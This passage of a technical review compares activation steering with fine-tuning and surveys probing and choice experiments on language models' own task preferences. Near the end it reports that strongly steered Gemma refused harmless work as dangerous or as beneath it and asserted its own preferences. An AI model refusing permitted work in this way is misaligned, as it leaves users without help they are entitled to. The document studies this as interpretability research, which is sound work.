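Conversely, a low-rank edit to h has the same effect on the next matrix's output as a low-rank change to that matrix, since W(h + BAh) = (W + WBA)h. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves a version of this for steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, assuming local linearity. *Why Steering Works* notes that adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, the constant the layer adds to every output.

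These identities cover one linear step. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extend the comparison to the gated linear unit (GLU), the kind of MLP that most modern language models use. It computes

GLU(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(a_g) ⊙ a_u, a_g = W_g h and a_u = W_u h

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry and φ is a nonlinear function. The vector φ(a_g) contains the gates, a_u contains the quantities they multiply, and W_d turns the product into the layer's output. If a researcher adds a small Δh to the input, the output changes by approximately

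W_d [ φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ].

The first term is the effect of moving the gates, and the second is the effect of moving what they multiply. Small changes to the three weight matrices give

(ΔW_d)m + W_d [ φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ].

The brackets have the same form, but fine-tuning has an extra term, (ΔW_d)m. Steering before the layer has no corresponding term because its effect must pass through the original W_d.

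In a layer with one unit, a weight update and a fixed shift to the input can have nearly the same effect at one input but different effects at another. Let all three weights be 1 and let φ(a) = max(a, 0), so the output is h² when h is positive. Raising W_d by 0.1 increases the output by 0.1h², which is 0.4 at h = 2 and 1.6 at h = 4. Adding 0.1 to the input instead increases the output by about 0.2h, which is also 0.4 at h = 2 but only 0.8 at h = 4.

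An input-dependent push of 0.05h would match the weight change at both points, to first order. The missing term is therefore a stronger argument against fixed vectors than against steering in general. In a full-sized layer, the push needed to match ΔW_d could be a complicated function of h that a simple adapter might not be able to compute.

### Why steer after the whole block

Adila and colleagues avoid the missing term by steering after the MLP, where an edit can write to the output directly. They then go one step further and steer after the whole block, once the skip connection has added the MLP's input back to its output. Their argument uses an "oracle", the edit that would exactly reproduce a fine-tuned model's activations:

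δh_oracle = h_FT − h_base.

An edit to the MLP's output alone can't account for changes that arrive through attention and the skip connection. In a Llama model on Winogrande, a commonsense reasoning test, the MLP's output was 40 to 70% as large as the block's total output across layers. This is indirect evidence, since an output's size needn't match how much fine-tuning changes it.

A fixed steering vector v has the same effect at either site, because adding it to the MLP's output just before the skip connection gives the same sum as adding it just after. The site matters for an input-dependent adapter because it determines what the adapter can read. Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025), an account by the same group, explains that an adapter at the block output can use both the skip-connection input and the transformed MLP output. Adila and colleagues also give the extreme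 case of W_d = 0, where the MLP outputs zero for every input, so an adapter that reads only that output can add only a constant vector.

### Functions that need both methods

So far the comparison suggests that a flexible enough steering edit could replace fine-tuning. Proposition 4.1 in the paper shows that, within one layer, neither can always replace the other. It starts from a block that computes x + W₂F(x), where F is a fixed nonlinear function, and applies both methods:

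ĝ(x) = (I + δh)(x + (W₂ + δW)F(x)).

Here δh is a learned matrix, so steering multiplies the whole output, x + W₂F(x), by I + δh. Steering alone (δW = 0) therefore applies the same matrix to x and W₂F(x). Fine-tuning alone (δh = 0) changes only the weights on F(x) and leaves the x term as it was. With both, the layer can produce almost any linear combination of x and F(x).

Another invented example applies this to a ranking of three options, with x = −2, −1 and 1. The function is F(x) = max(x, 0), and the output is the option's value. Before any edit, the values are −2, −1 and 2.

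| Method | Values of the three options | Possible strict orders |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | −2β, −β, 2β | 2 |
| Fine-tuning only | −2, −1, any number | 3 |
| Both | −2a, −a, any number | 6 |

Steering alone can only keep the original order or reverse it. Fine-tuning alone can move the third option anywhere, but it can't swap the first two because the fine-tuning term F is zero for both. Together they can produce all six orders, because a negative steering coefficient a swaps the first two options and the weight on F places the third.

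The published proof needs a small correction. If A is the desired matrix of coefficients on x and B the desired matrix of coefficients on F(x), then I + δh = A and δW = A⁻¹B − W₂, but the proof uses (A − I)⁻¹ instead of A⁻¹. The conclusion still holds whenever A is invertible.

The more serious limitation is that the proposition keeps F fixed and covers only what each edit can do at one point in the network. Real fine-tuning can change the weights inside F, and later layers can separate or combine F's outputs, so the three-order limit in the example doesn't apply to a whole fine-tuned model.

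"Steering" in these results also means something much more powerful than adding an average difference between two groups of texts. The main method in the paper is

h ← h + W₂φ(W₁h)

at every layer, where W₁ and W₂ are new trained matrices (this W₂ is separate from the one in the proposition) and φ can be nonlinear or simply the identity. The adapter depends on the input, and its matrices come from optimisation on a task. Its accuracy, close to that of full fine-tuning on several benchmarks, is therefore poor evidence about what a fixed cheese vector can do.

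The equivalence also holds only for small changes. To first order, doubling a vector's strength doubles its effect on the output. Hewitt trained one direction to produce four behaviors at four strengths, which is hard to reconcile with that approximation over the whole range.

### From a weight change to one vector

Compressing a weight change into a fixed vector discards the part of its effect that depends on the input. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) multiply a trained LoRA update by a strength s and take the derivative of each hidden activation with respect to s at s = 0. This derivative is a direction in activation space, but it differs between inputs, so they average it over a dataset to get a single steering vector.

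The analysis bounds two sources of error. Treating the response as linear in s introduces an error that grows with s². Replacing each input's derivative with the average introduces another, which can be large when the derivatives vary widely.

The averaging error is the one that can destroy a ranking. In the cheese example, the original edit is a gated push that changes C1, C2 and C3 by −2.0, −1.2 and −0.4, leaving them at −1.0, −0.6 and −0.2. Applying the average change of −1.2 to all three leaves them at −0.2, −0.6 and −1.0. Both edits produce the same three values, and so the same topic average, but only the original edit reverses their order.

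### Which attention weights change

Attention allows a more precise comparison because its matrices have separate functions. The value and output matrices determine what a token contributes to the residual stream, while the query and key matrices determine which tokens contribute and how much. Steering the residual stream alters the queries, keys, values and MLP outputs all at once (*Don't Lose Focus*, 2026), whereas a weight update can change just one of them.

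*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* studies rank-one LoRA updates in linear attention, a simplified form without the step that turns attention scores into weights summing to 1. If W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the query, key, value and output matrices, attention at a position with activation x adds

Σⱼ (q·kⱼ) W_O W_V xⱼ

to the residual stream, where q = W_Q x, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ and the sum runs over the tokens xⱼ in the context. Changing W_V to W_V + baᵀ adds

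[ Σⱼ (q·kⱼ)(a·xⱼ) ] W_O b.

The bracket is a single number, so the shift always lies along W_O b, whatever the data. An update to W_O likewise confines the shift to one direction. Unlike a fixed vector, the shift still varies in size with the prompt. Either update could reorder options along the one direction it controls.

A rank-one update to the query matrix works differently. Replacing W_Q with W_Q + baᵀ adds

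(a·x) Σⱼ (b·kⱼ) W_O W_V xⱼ.

Now the direction is a weighted sum of what the context tokens contribute. Suppose b matches the keys of tokens about long ageing. If a prompt describes an aged Gouda and a fresh Feta, the update adds more of what the Gouda tokens contribute, and if the Feta is aged and the Gouda young, it adds more of what the Feta tokens contribute. One small weight change can push in different directions for different prompts because it changes which information the model retrieves.

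The paper proves that query and key updates both produce these context-dependent directions. How closely they resemble fixed-direction steering depends on the distribution of inputs. If every prompt contains similar tokens, the directions may be nearly the same across prompts. In experiments, value and output updates produced exactly rank-one shifts, as predicted. Query and key updates spread their shifts over more directions and needed larger weight changes for comparable effects on behavior. When all the matrices were trainable, the query and key changes contributed meaningfully, and their effects didn't simply add to those of the value and output changes.

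A low-rank weight update therefore doesn't guarantee a low-rank change in activations. This result is exact only for linear attention, but softmax attention adds another nonlinearity, so there is no reason to expect query and key updates to become simpler. Whether DPO mostly produces a single direction in practice has to be tested separately.

### A weight edit that is also gated steering

A recent edit to a small language model shows how the two descriptions can coincide. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B without using gradients. Qwen often got stuck in reasoning loops. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

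Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing productive reasoning with a looping version of it. The normalised difference between the average activations gave a loop direction u, much as in ordinary contrastive steering. Astra then edited the matrices that write the output of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. For 64 selected columns wⱼ in each matrix, it made the change

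wⱼ ← wⱼ − 6(u·wⱼ)u.

A column that had written +0.1 along u now wrote −0.5, so activity that used to push the model towards looping pushed it away. The whole change to each matrix has the form ΔW = uvᵀ, where the entries of v are −6(u·wⱼ) for the edited columns and zero elsewhere. When the MLP's hidden activation is h, the edit adds

(uvᵀ)h = (v·h)u

to the output. This is a gated push. The gate reads the MLP's hidden activation instead of the residual stream, but the form is the same.

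Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, reach the same conclusion, arguing that Astra's edit is activation steering combined with clever use of synthetic data. They improved the edit by training the vector that sets the strength while keeping the direction fixed. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026), a separate analysis of the published weights, also supports the gated description. It found that the 64 neurons wrote 40 to 56% more along u on looping text than on finished answers, so the edit steers more strongly when the model is looping.

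Barry also replaced Astra's search for v with a linear program. The constraints specified a push away from u on looping tokens and almost no push on productive ones, with penalties when both couldn't be satisfied. With Astra's direction, this version changed about an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. The data still had only two labels, looping and productive. A researcher with graded cheese tasks could set a different target for v·h on each example and try to fit a ranking in the same way.

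Syed's own weight edit to the same Qwen model belongs at the other end of the table because it was close to fixed-vector steering, while Astra's depended on the input. Gradient descent concentrated the changes on a few channels in the first three layers whose activations were almost constant. Changing the weights attached to a nearly constant channel adds nearly the same vector every time. Syed trained only four columns of these weights, then replaced the edit with three fixed vectors added to the original model. Accuracy on 96 problems was 45.8% with the fixed vectors, 42.7% with the weight edit and 11.5% for the original model. The replacement wasn't perfect, since the model finished its reasoning on 57 problems with the vectors and 69 with the edit.

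*From Weights to Activations* argues that steering is still a distinct form of adaptation because it is local and reversible and leaves the parameters unchanged. These differences matter in practice, although a researcher can also undo a weight edit by restoring a saved copy of the original weights. For expressive limits, it is more useful to compare how the added vector varies with the input. Some steering also has no simple equivalent as a weight edit. For example, token-localised steering depends on which tokens the researcher marks. An edited matrix acts on every token and can favour C3 over C1 only if the activations distinguish them.

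## Probing studies: how finely models represent their own preferences

A gated push could reverse the order of the cheese tasks because its gate could read a different value from each one. If a model's activations recorded only that a task was about cheese, no gate could treat C1 and C3 differently. Researchers use probes to find out how much detail the activations contain. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a quantity from activations without changing the language model.

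Gilg and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's own utilities. They drew 6,000 tasks from five public sources, which included real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and a language model sorted the tasks into 14 topics. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B each chose between pairs of tasks, and these choices gave every task a fitted utility. The researchers then showed the model each task on its own and recorded the residual stream h near the end of the prompt. The probe predicts the task's utility as

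û = w·h + b

where the weights w and the constant b come from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. The direction of w is the preference vector. The probe scores one task at a time and never compares two, so any ranking comes from sorting the scores.

The researchers trained the probes on 5,000 tasks and tested them on 1,000 others, using utilities from a separate round of choices for the test. The Pearson correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. When the training set contained no tasks from the topic being tested, the correlations fell to 0.834 and 0.872.

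An earlier forum post on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports similar results for Gemma, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.82 on a set of 10,000 training tasks in 12 topics. The probe also correctly predicted 77% of the model's choices between two tasks. The fitted utilities themselves predict only about 87%, so the probe was fairly close to the highest possible score.

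### How much the text alone predicts

A probe might predict preferences from what a task is about, without detecting anything like a value. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that represents a passage's content as a vector. The probes on both language models predicted preferences better than this baseline, and the gap widened when the researchers left the tested topic out of training.

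The baseline result depends heavily on the choice of encoder. The original baseline, a small encoder with 22 million parameters, reached a correlation of only 0.35 on held-out topics. In the comments on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a reader called this comparison unfair and suggested the much larger Qwen encoder, which came close to the 0.63 reached by Gemma's activations before instruction tuning. Instruction-tuned Gemma still did considerably better, at 0.82, but the text explains much more of the preferences than the first baseline suggested.

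Probes on Gemma's second layer, where the model has done little processing, also reached a correlation of about 0.6. The advantage of the later layers could come from a representation of value or only from a better representation of the tasks. The commenter proposed training probes on one model's activations to predict another model's preferences. If each model's activations predicted its own preferences best, a generally better representation of the tasks couldn't explain the result.

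### Why a high correlation can hide a missing ranking

None of these correlations establishes that a probe can rank tasks within a topic. Suppose 80% of the variance in utilities lies between topics and 20% within them. Consider a probe that gives every task the average utility of its topic. If the total variance is 1, the probe's scores have a variance of 0.8 and a covariance of 0.8 with the utilities, so

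r = 0.8 / √(0.8 × 1) = √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

This is higher than Gemma's 0.867, yet the probe gives all the cheese tasks the same score.

More generally, let B be the share of the variance that lies between topics, and let ρ be the correlation that remains after subtracting each topic's average from both the predictions and the utilities. The overall correlation must satisfy

r² ≤ B + (1 − B)ρ².

Solving for ρ gives the lowest within-topic correlation that could produce a given overall result.

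| Variance between topics | Lowest ρ for Gemma (r = 0.867) | Lowest ρ for Qwen (r = 0.943) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

The share depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. The researchers included mathematics and fiction, which Gemma strongly prefers, and harmful requests, which it strongly avoids, so differences between topics could account for much of the variance.

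Leaving a topic out of training only partly solves the problem. The probe can't memorise the average utility of a topic it has never seen, but it may be able to estimate it from related topics. For example, a probe trained on harmful requests might give low scores to questions about security. Gilg and colleagues pooled the predictions for all the held-out topics before calculating the correlation, so the figures of 0.834 and 0.872 also reflect differences between topics. The forum post calls its 0.86 a "within-topic" result, meaning that the tested topics also appeared in training, but this correlation was also calculated across all the topics together.

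*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a replication on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in which the probe reached an overall correlation of 0.915 on held-out tasks but performed poorly on safety-related topics. The post suggests that refusals made the utilities for these topics noisy, since the model refused about 35% of harmful requests. The poor results may therefore reflect bad measurements of the preferences rather than a lack of detail in the activations.

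The best evidence for ranking within topics comes from Gilg and colleagues' test of whether the preference vector was unique. They removed that direction from Gemma's activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. At each step they also trained probes with one of 13 topics left out, measured the correlation on the missing topic, and averaged the 13 results. Differences between topic averages can't raise a correlation calculated within one topic. The averaged correlation collapsed after the first removal, so the original direction must have ranked tasks within unfamiliar topics better than chance.

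However, the correlation on a mixed set of tasks barely fell as the researchers removed more directions. They attribute the later probes' success to topic-specific features. The preference vector seems to encode some ranking that applies within many topics, but a probe can score almost as well on the mixed set without it.

### Changing the preference without changing the task

Another way to separate a task's content from its value is to change the model's preferences and keep the task the same. Gilg and colleagues did this with prompts such as "you adore cheese" and "you hate cheese". They wrote six tasks on each of eight subjects, including cats, gardening and astronomy. For every task, they compared the change in how often the model chose it with the change in the probe's score. Across tasks on the prompted subject, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

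This is strong evidence that the probe tracks changes in topic-level preferences, but weaker evidence about ranking, for much the same reason as before. The positive prompts push the choices up and the negative prompts push them down. If 90% of the variance in these shifts lay between the two kinds of prompt, a probe that detected only the kind of prompt would also score √0.9, or about 0.95, even if it could not distinguish a tasting note from an explanation of rennet.

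A harder version of the test put a subject into an unrelated type of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. With prompts that expressed a like or dislike for the subject alone, the correlation was 0.86. The researchers then used 48 prompts that set the two attributes against each other, for example by saying that the model loves cheese but finds mathematics tedious, and the correlation was 0.88. These prompts don't specify how to weigh the love of cheese against the dislike of mathematics, so the probe followed a trade-off that came from the model. Two attributes allow finer distinctions than one topic label, although many tasks can still share both.

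The finest of these tests changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. For example, the character might be fascinated by TED talks on AI in one version and find them painfully dull in the other. The researchers compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. On Gemma, the task that matched the changed sentence came first in 36 of 40 comparisons, when less than one would be expected by chance. On Qwen it came first in 26 of 28, and both misses involved the same mathematics problem. A probe that responded to any mention of the subject would have failed this test, because both versions mention it.

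*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that in all four of Gemma's misses, the target came second to a similar task. The test therefore shows that the probe can pick out a narrow interest from a varied set of tasks, but it does not establish whether the probe can rank similar tasks within a topic. A more direct test would describe someone who loves aged cheese and dislikes fresh cheese, then check how the probe ranks several cheese tasks.

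The forum post also describes a test of the whole ranking, in which the researchers fitted new utilities to the choices Gemma made under the prompts about single subjects. The new utilities correlated at only 0.11 with the original ones, so the prompts had changed the preferences a great deal. The probe, which had been trained without such prompts, predicted the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63 and the preferred task in 66% of pairs, down from 77% under normal conditions. A probe that had learned only the model's usual preferences would have done worse.

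Prompts that give the model a different character produced a similar result. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, whose utilities correlated at −0.146 with the usual assistant's. The probe trained on the usual assistant still predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.243. They also compared 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topics. When the probe read the end of a reply that carried out the request, the harmful versions scored on average 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones for the assistant but 1.15 points higher for the evil character. The text encoder's scores did not reverse. The probe's scores reversed only on Gemma and only at that position. In the other settings, the gap shrank but did not change sign.

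Some of the information about these characters also lies outside the preference vector. After removing the first direction, the researchers found a second that predicted the utilities of different characters almost as well, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58 for the first. They conclude that the changes in preference occupy at least two dimensions.

### Controls for comparisons within a topic

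Some preferences don't fit on a single utility scale. Someone might choose Gouda over Brie, Brie over Feta, and Feta over Gouda. Training a linear probe on the differences between options may look like a way to capture such a cycle, but

w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B.

The probe on the left gives the same result as scoring each option separately and subtracting one score from the other. The differences around the cycle of three cheeses must therefore add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

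Kirin (2026) uses this identity in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* to correct an earlier version of the same paper. The experiments tested whether the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its layers four times for each token, predict which of two replies a person preferred. Both replies always answered the same conversation, so knowing the average for a topic wouldn't help. However, the preferences were people's rather than the model's own.

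The first version reported an accuracy of 84.5% for a linear probe trained on differences and 21.75% for one that labelled each reply separately, and concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. A larger nonlinear evaluator scored 95.2%. In Kirin's corrected results, the probe trained on differences picks the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs, the probe that labels replies separately does so in 60.8%, and the evaluator does so in 64.7%. Three controls account for the changes.

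The evaluator's original test always put the preferred reply first. The evaluator scored 94.9% on a repeat of that test but 19.2% when the replies were swapped, because it had learned to favour whichever reply came first. Kirin now scores each pair in both orders and averages the results.

Splitting the data at random caused problems for both linear probes. Each pair supplied two examples for the difference probe, one the exact negative of the other, and a random split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The second probe was often trained on one reply from a pair and tested on the other. The two replies shared almost all their text but had opposite labels, which pushed the probe's accuracy below chance. Keeping both halves of each pair in the same set removes both problems.

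The third control concerns long conversations. In a second version of the paper, Kirin cut off the ends of these conversations, where the replies differ. This made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, and another 34 were already identical. The scoring counted all 649 as errors, which made the difference probe look four to five points worse than it was. The latest version keeps the end of each conversation and counts ties as half correct.

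Kirin also compared two small nonlinear networks, since a nonlinear network could in principle represent a cycle. One scored each reply separately and reached 64.9%, and the other read both together and reached 65.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 percentage points, so it is unclear whether reading the replies together helps.

These accuracies aren't directly comparable with the 77% for Gemma's task choices, because the models differ, human preference labels are noisy, and Kirin averaged the activations over many tokens. Still, a test that compares cheese tasks with each other would need the same precautions. Gilg and colleagues already guard against leakage by testing on separate tasks, with utilities from a separate round of choices.

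### Reading several dimensions for each topic

A linear probe reads one direction, but preferences within a topic may depend on several. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) studies this with text encoders and people's votes. Its 11 datasets come from online discussions on topics including abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage. In each test, the method must use a participant's written opinion to predict which of two statements by other people the participant rated higher.

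The usual approach is to turn each text into a vector and choose the statement with the higher cosine similarity to the participant's opinion. Blair and colleagues instead kept the encoder frozen and learned a projection L for each topic from participants' votes. If ψ(a) is the vector for the opinion and ψ(x) the vector for a statement, the predicted utility is

U(a, x) = −‖Lᵀψ(a) − Lᵀψ(x)‖².

The projection reduces each vector to 20 numbers, and the researchers assume that participants prefer statements close to their own opinion in this smaller space. The comparison also included an encoder they fine-tuned on synthetic examples of agreement and disagreement.

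| Method | Real votes | Difficult examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Projection for each topic | 77.6% | 81.1% |

In the difficult examples, one statement repeats much of the participant's wording but reverses the opinion, while the other expresses the same opinion in different words. Cosine similarity is often higher for the statement with the repeated wording. For BGE-large, another widely used encoder, accuracy fell from 59.2% on real votes to 6.3% on these examples. A steering vector made from similar texts could have the same weakness, encoding a cheese review's vocabulary instead of its opinion.

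The projection did better than the fine-tuned encoder on real votes, but the comparison was unfair because the projection was trained on votes about the topic being tested and the encoder was not. The fine-tuning was also light, using LoRA on 750 synthetic examples for 46 steps. The projection matched the fine-tuned encoder with only about 50 labelled comparisons from the topic, which suggests that topic-specific data explains much of its advantage.

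The result does show that the frozen vectors contained detailed information about opinions within a topic, since a linear projection could extract it. One dimension was not enough to extract all of it, as accuracy rose with the number of dimensions up to about 20. These are people's preferences represented in a text encoder, so a language model's own preferences about cheese tasks could need more or fewer dimensions.

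### Why a readable direction may not work for steering

A probe that ranked every cheese task correctly might still be useless for changing the ranking. As in derivation one, adding the probe's weight vector w to every task's activations raises all the readings by the same amount, so it would not change the model's choices if they depended only on those readings.

The model may also not use the direction that the probe reads. Suppose two entries in the activations always hold the same number x, which represents a task's value, but later layers use only the second. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads x perfectly, but adding a vector along (1, 0) changes only the first entry, which raises the probe's reading without changing the model's choices. A probe with the perpendicular weights (0, 1) would also read x perfectly, and adding a vector along (0, 1) would change the model's choices.

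Gilg and colleagues found a similar pattern across characters. Probes trained on different characters had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, but each probe was a better predictor of the other characters' utilities than its own character's utilities were. Probes can therefore recover related information from different directions, so their accuracy alone is not enough to identify which direction the model uses.

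The researchers also removed the preference vector from the activations at every token while Gemma chose between tasks. Gemma's usual choice stayed the same in 98 to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction left 75 to 96% of choices unchanged, so this kind of edit could affect choices. The preference vector was evidently not necessary for most choices, perhaps because other directions carried enough of the same information. Removing one of 5,376 directions may also be too small a change.

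Accurate probes did not guarantee effective steering either. Adding the preference vector strongly affected only Gemma's choices, even though the probe's correlation at the steered layers was higher on Qwen (0.946) than on Gemma (0.874).

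## Choice experiments: whether steering can rank options

Steering with the preference vector can determine Gemma-3-27B's choice between almost any two tasks. Gilg and colleagues tested 150 pairs of tasks, each presented in both orders, adding the vector at layer 23 over the text of one task and subtracting it over the other. They expressed the steering strength c as a fraction of the average activation length at that layer. As c increased from −0.06 to +0.06, the chance that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

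The swing was about the same size for pairs of harmless tasks, pairs of harmful tasks and mixed pairs. When prompts gave Gemma one of six other characters, the same vector moved the average from about 0.05 to about 0.95. The evil character normally prefers harmful tasks, but it chose the harmless task when positive steering was applied to it.

The researchers picked layer 23 using a separate set of 50 pairs, although 38 of the 150 pairs in the main test contained a task from that set. They chose the ±0.06 range after seeing the results, partly because Gemma's text became less coherent at higher strengths. The results at the ends of that range may therefore slightly overstate the effect, but neither choice could create a swing this large when random directions produce none.

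Steering worked mainly from layer 17 to layer 26, and another experiment suggests why it stopped working after that. Gilg and colleagues took a prompt that listed two tasks and copied the activations at its end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message, into a prompt that listed the same tasks in the opposite order. Copying a single layer rarely changed Gemma's choice up to layer 24, changed it more than half the time from layer 28 to layer 34, and had almost no effect from layer 35 on. By the late-20s layers, the result of the comparison seems to be stored at the end-of-turn token, so steering the text of each task no longer changes the choice.

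Some of the information at this token is only a position, such as "the second task". In a follow-up, copying the token's activations from one prompt to another changed about 84% of choices when both prompts contained the same tasks, and still changed about 31% when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks. Steering at this token could therefore favour a position in the prompt, regardless of which task is there.

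### Who supplies the order

Opposite pushes of this size could probably put any two cheese tasks in either order. In the six-task example, a 99% chance of choosing one task over another requires a utility gap of 2.33. If a researcher adds 2.33 in C3's favor to a comparison that C1 originally leads by 0.8, C3 leads by 1.53 and wins about 94% of the time.

But the researcher would be choosing that order, and swapping the signs would reverse it with the same vector. Longer lists would work the same way, with a separate strength for each task.

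The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the direction affects choice, but little evidence about how detailed a preference it encodes. Gilg and colleagues break down their results by harmfulness, not topic, so they don't report how well the method works when both tasks are about the same topic.

Token-localised steering could still help to measure the ranking the model already has. A researcher could look for the smallest steering strength c that reverses each choice. If the choice between one pair of cheese tasks reverses at c = 0.01 and the choice between another pair reverses at c = 0.03, the tasks in the first pair are presumably closer in utility.

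### Pushing only one task

Steering only one task gave a swing of about 0.50, roughly half as much as steering both. With two harmless tasks, nearly all of the swing came from negative pushes. A strong enough negative push made Gemma choose the other task every time, but a positive push raised the chance of choosing the steered task only slightly, leaving it near 0.5.

Gilg and colleagues suggest that this is saturation, because Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly and has little room to go higher. Two other results fit this explanation. Positive and negative pushes had similar effects when both tasks were harmful. When Gemma played the evil character, which places a low value on harmless tasks, a positive push on one of two harmless tasks raised the probability of choosing it to more than 0.7.

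With a ceiling of this kind, strong steering towards a topic could erase the order of tasks within it, even if the vector pushed every task in the topic equally. Suppose no task's utility can exceed 1.5. Raising the three cheese tasks by 1.0 would then give 1.5, 1.5 and 1.2, so C1 and C2 would tie. Raising them by 1.3 would make all three tie. It is uncertain whether Gemma's ceiling works like this, because the researchers measured choices between pairs and didn't refit the utilities under steering.

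### Weaker effects in other tests

The earlier forum version, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports a much smaller effect on Gemma. It used 300 borderline pairs, on which the unsteered model chose the first task between 20% and 80% of the time. Steering at 3% of the activation length shifted the probability by about 17%, compared with less than 1% for random directions. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference, because the forum version used a probe trained at layer 31 and the later layer-by-layer test found that steering works best at layer 23. The choice of pairs can't explain the weaker effect, since borderline choices should be the easiest to change.

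Steering had almost no effect on Qwen-3.5-122B. Gilg and colleagues tried six layers on ten pairs, and the swing between c = −0.05 and c = +0.05 never exceeded 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. They raised the strength as high as c = 2.0 at the layer with the largest swing, but the swing stayed between 0.05 and 0.17, with no steady trend. They point out that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, and that steering along a single direction tends to work less well on such models.

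The pilot may also have missed the right layers. On Gemma, steering worked from about 27% to 42% of the way through the network. On Qwen, the pilot tested layers 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90% of the way through, all outside that range. Ten pairs are enough to make a Gemma-sized effect very unlikely at the tested layers, but not to show that steering fails on Qwen in general.

### The same push at every token

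Adding the preference vector everywhere changed how Gemma responded to tasks in general. Gilg and colleagues tested this with open-ended prompts, such as "tell me about yourself" or a request to do something. With a strong negative push, Gemma treated harmless requests as dangerous. It asserted preferences of its own and refused work as beneath it when the push was strongly positive. Asked to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, it answered 0 at the negative end and 12 at the positive end.

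These prompts didn't offer a choice between two tasks, so the results can't show whether Gemma's ranking changed. The constant-shift derivation predicts no change, but it ignores the nonlinear layers. A direct test would add the vector to both tasks with the same sign and see whether Gemma's choices changed.

The effect of steering every token also depended on the character in the prompt. At c = +0.03, a judge model's average rating of how evil the answers were rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for the evil character but stayed at the bottom of the scale for the ordinary assistant. The vector seems to have strengthened a stance that came from the prompt. If topic preferences work similarly, positive steering might exaggerate whatever ranking the model already had in that context, but it wouldn't create a new one.

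### Uniform and graded pushes

*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) comes closer to testing how uniform steering affects differences within a group. It studies scalar implicatures. For example, someone who says "some pets sleep in the sun" usually implies that not all pets do. The strength of the implicature varies with the words, and "warm" rarely implies "not hot". Cho assembled 121 pairs of weaker and stronger words and tested whether steering towards the implied meaning preserves these differences.

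Each pair had three kinds of sentence: one with the weaker word, one with the stronger word and one that denied the stronger word ("not all pets sleep in the sun"). Cho subtracted the representations of the stronger sentences from those of the denials to get one steering direction for all pairs, then added it to the representation of the sentence with the weaker word. Cho counted the result as the implied reading if its cosine similarity to the denial was higher than to the stronger sentence.

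Uniform steering used the same strength for every pair. For graded steering, Cho used earlier experiments with people to sort the pairs into five grades, then applied stronger steering to pairs with stronger implicatures.

This closely resembles ranking inside a steered region. One direction raises all 121 pairs together, as a cheese vector might raise all cheese tasks, and the pairs' original order corresponds to the within-topic ranking. To check whether the pairs kept that order, Cho used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

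| Model | Uniform steering | Graded steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| OLMo | −0.02 | 0.38 |

Both methods made implied readings much more common, and uniform steering had the larger effect. Uniform steering would therefore have scored higher on a test that counted only the overall increase, even though it did not preserve the order of the items.

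Cho's scoring method may explain why uniform steering lost the order of the options, even though the constant-shift derivation implies that it should preserve it. Suppose three sentences have scores of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and any score above zero counts as an implied reading. Adding 1.0 gives 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The scores keep their order, but all three sentences now count as implied readings, so the count can't separate them. Implied readings were rare before steering and very common after uniform steering, so many pairs may have gone from almost no implied readings to almost all. Weaker uniform steering might have preserved more of the order.

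The results for graded steering also have two possible explanations. The grades may have restored some of the differences between pairs, or the weaker average push may have kept more pairs below the ceiling. Assigning the same five strengths to the pairs at random would distinguish between these explanations.

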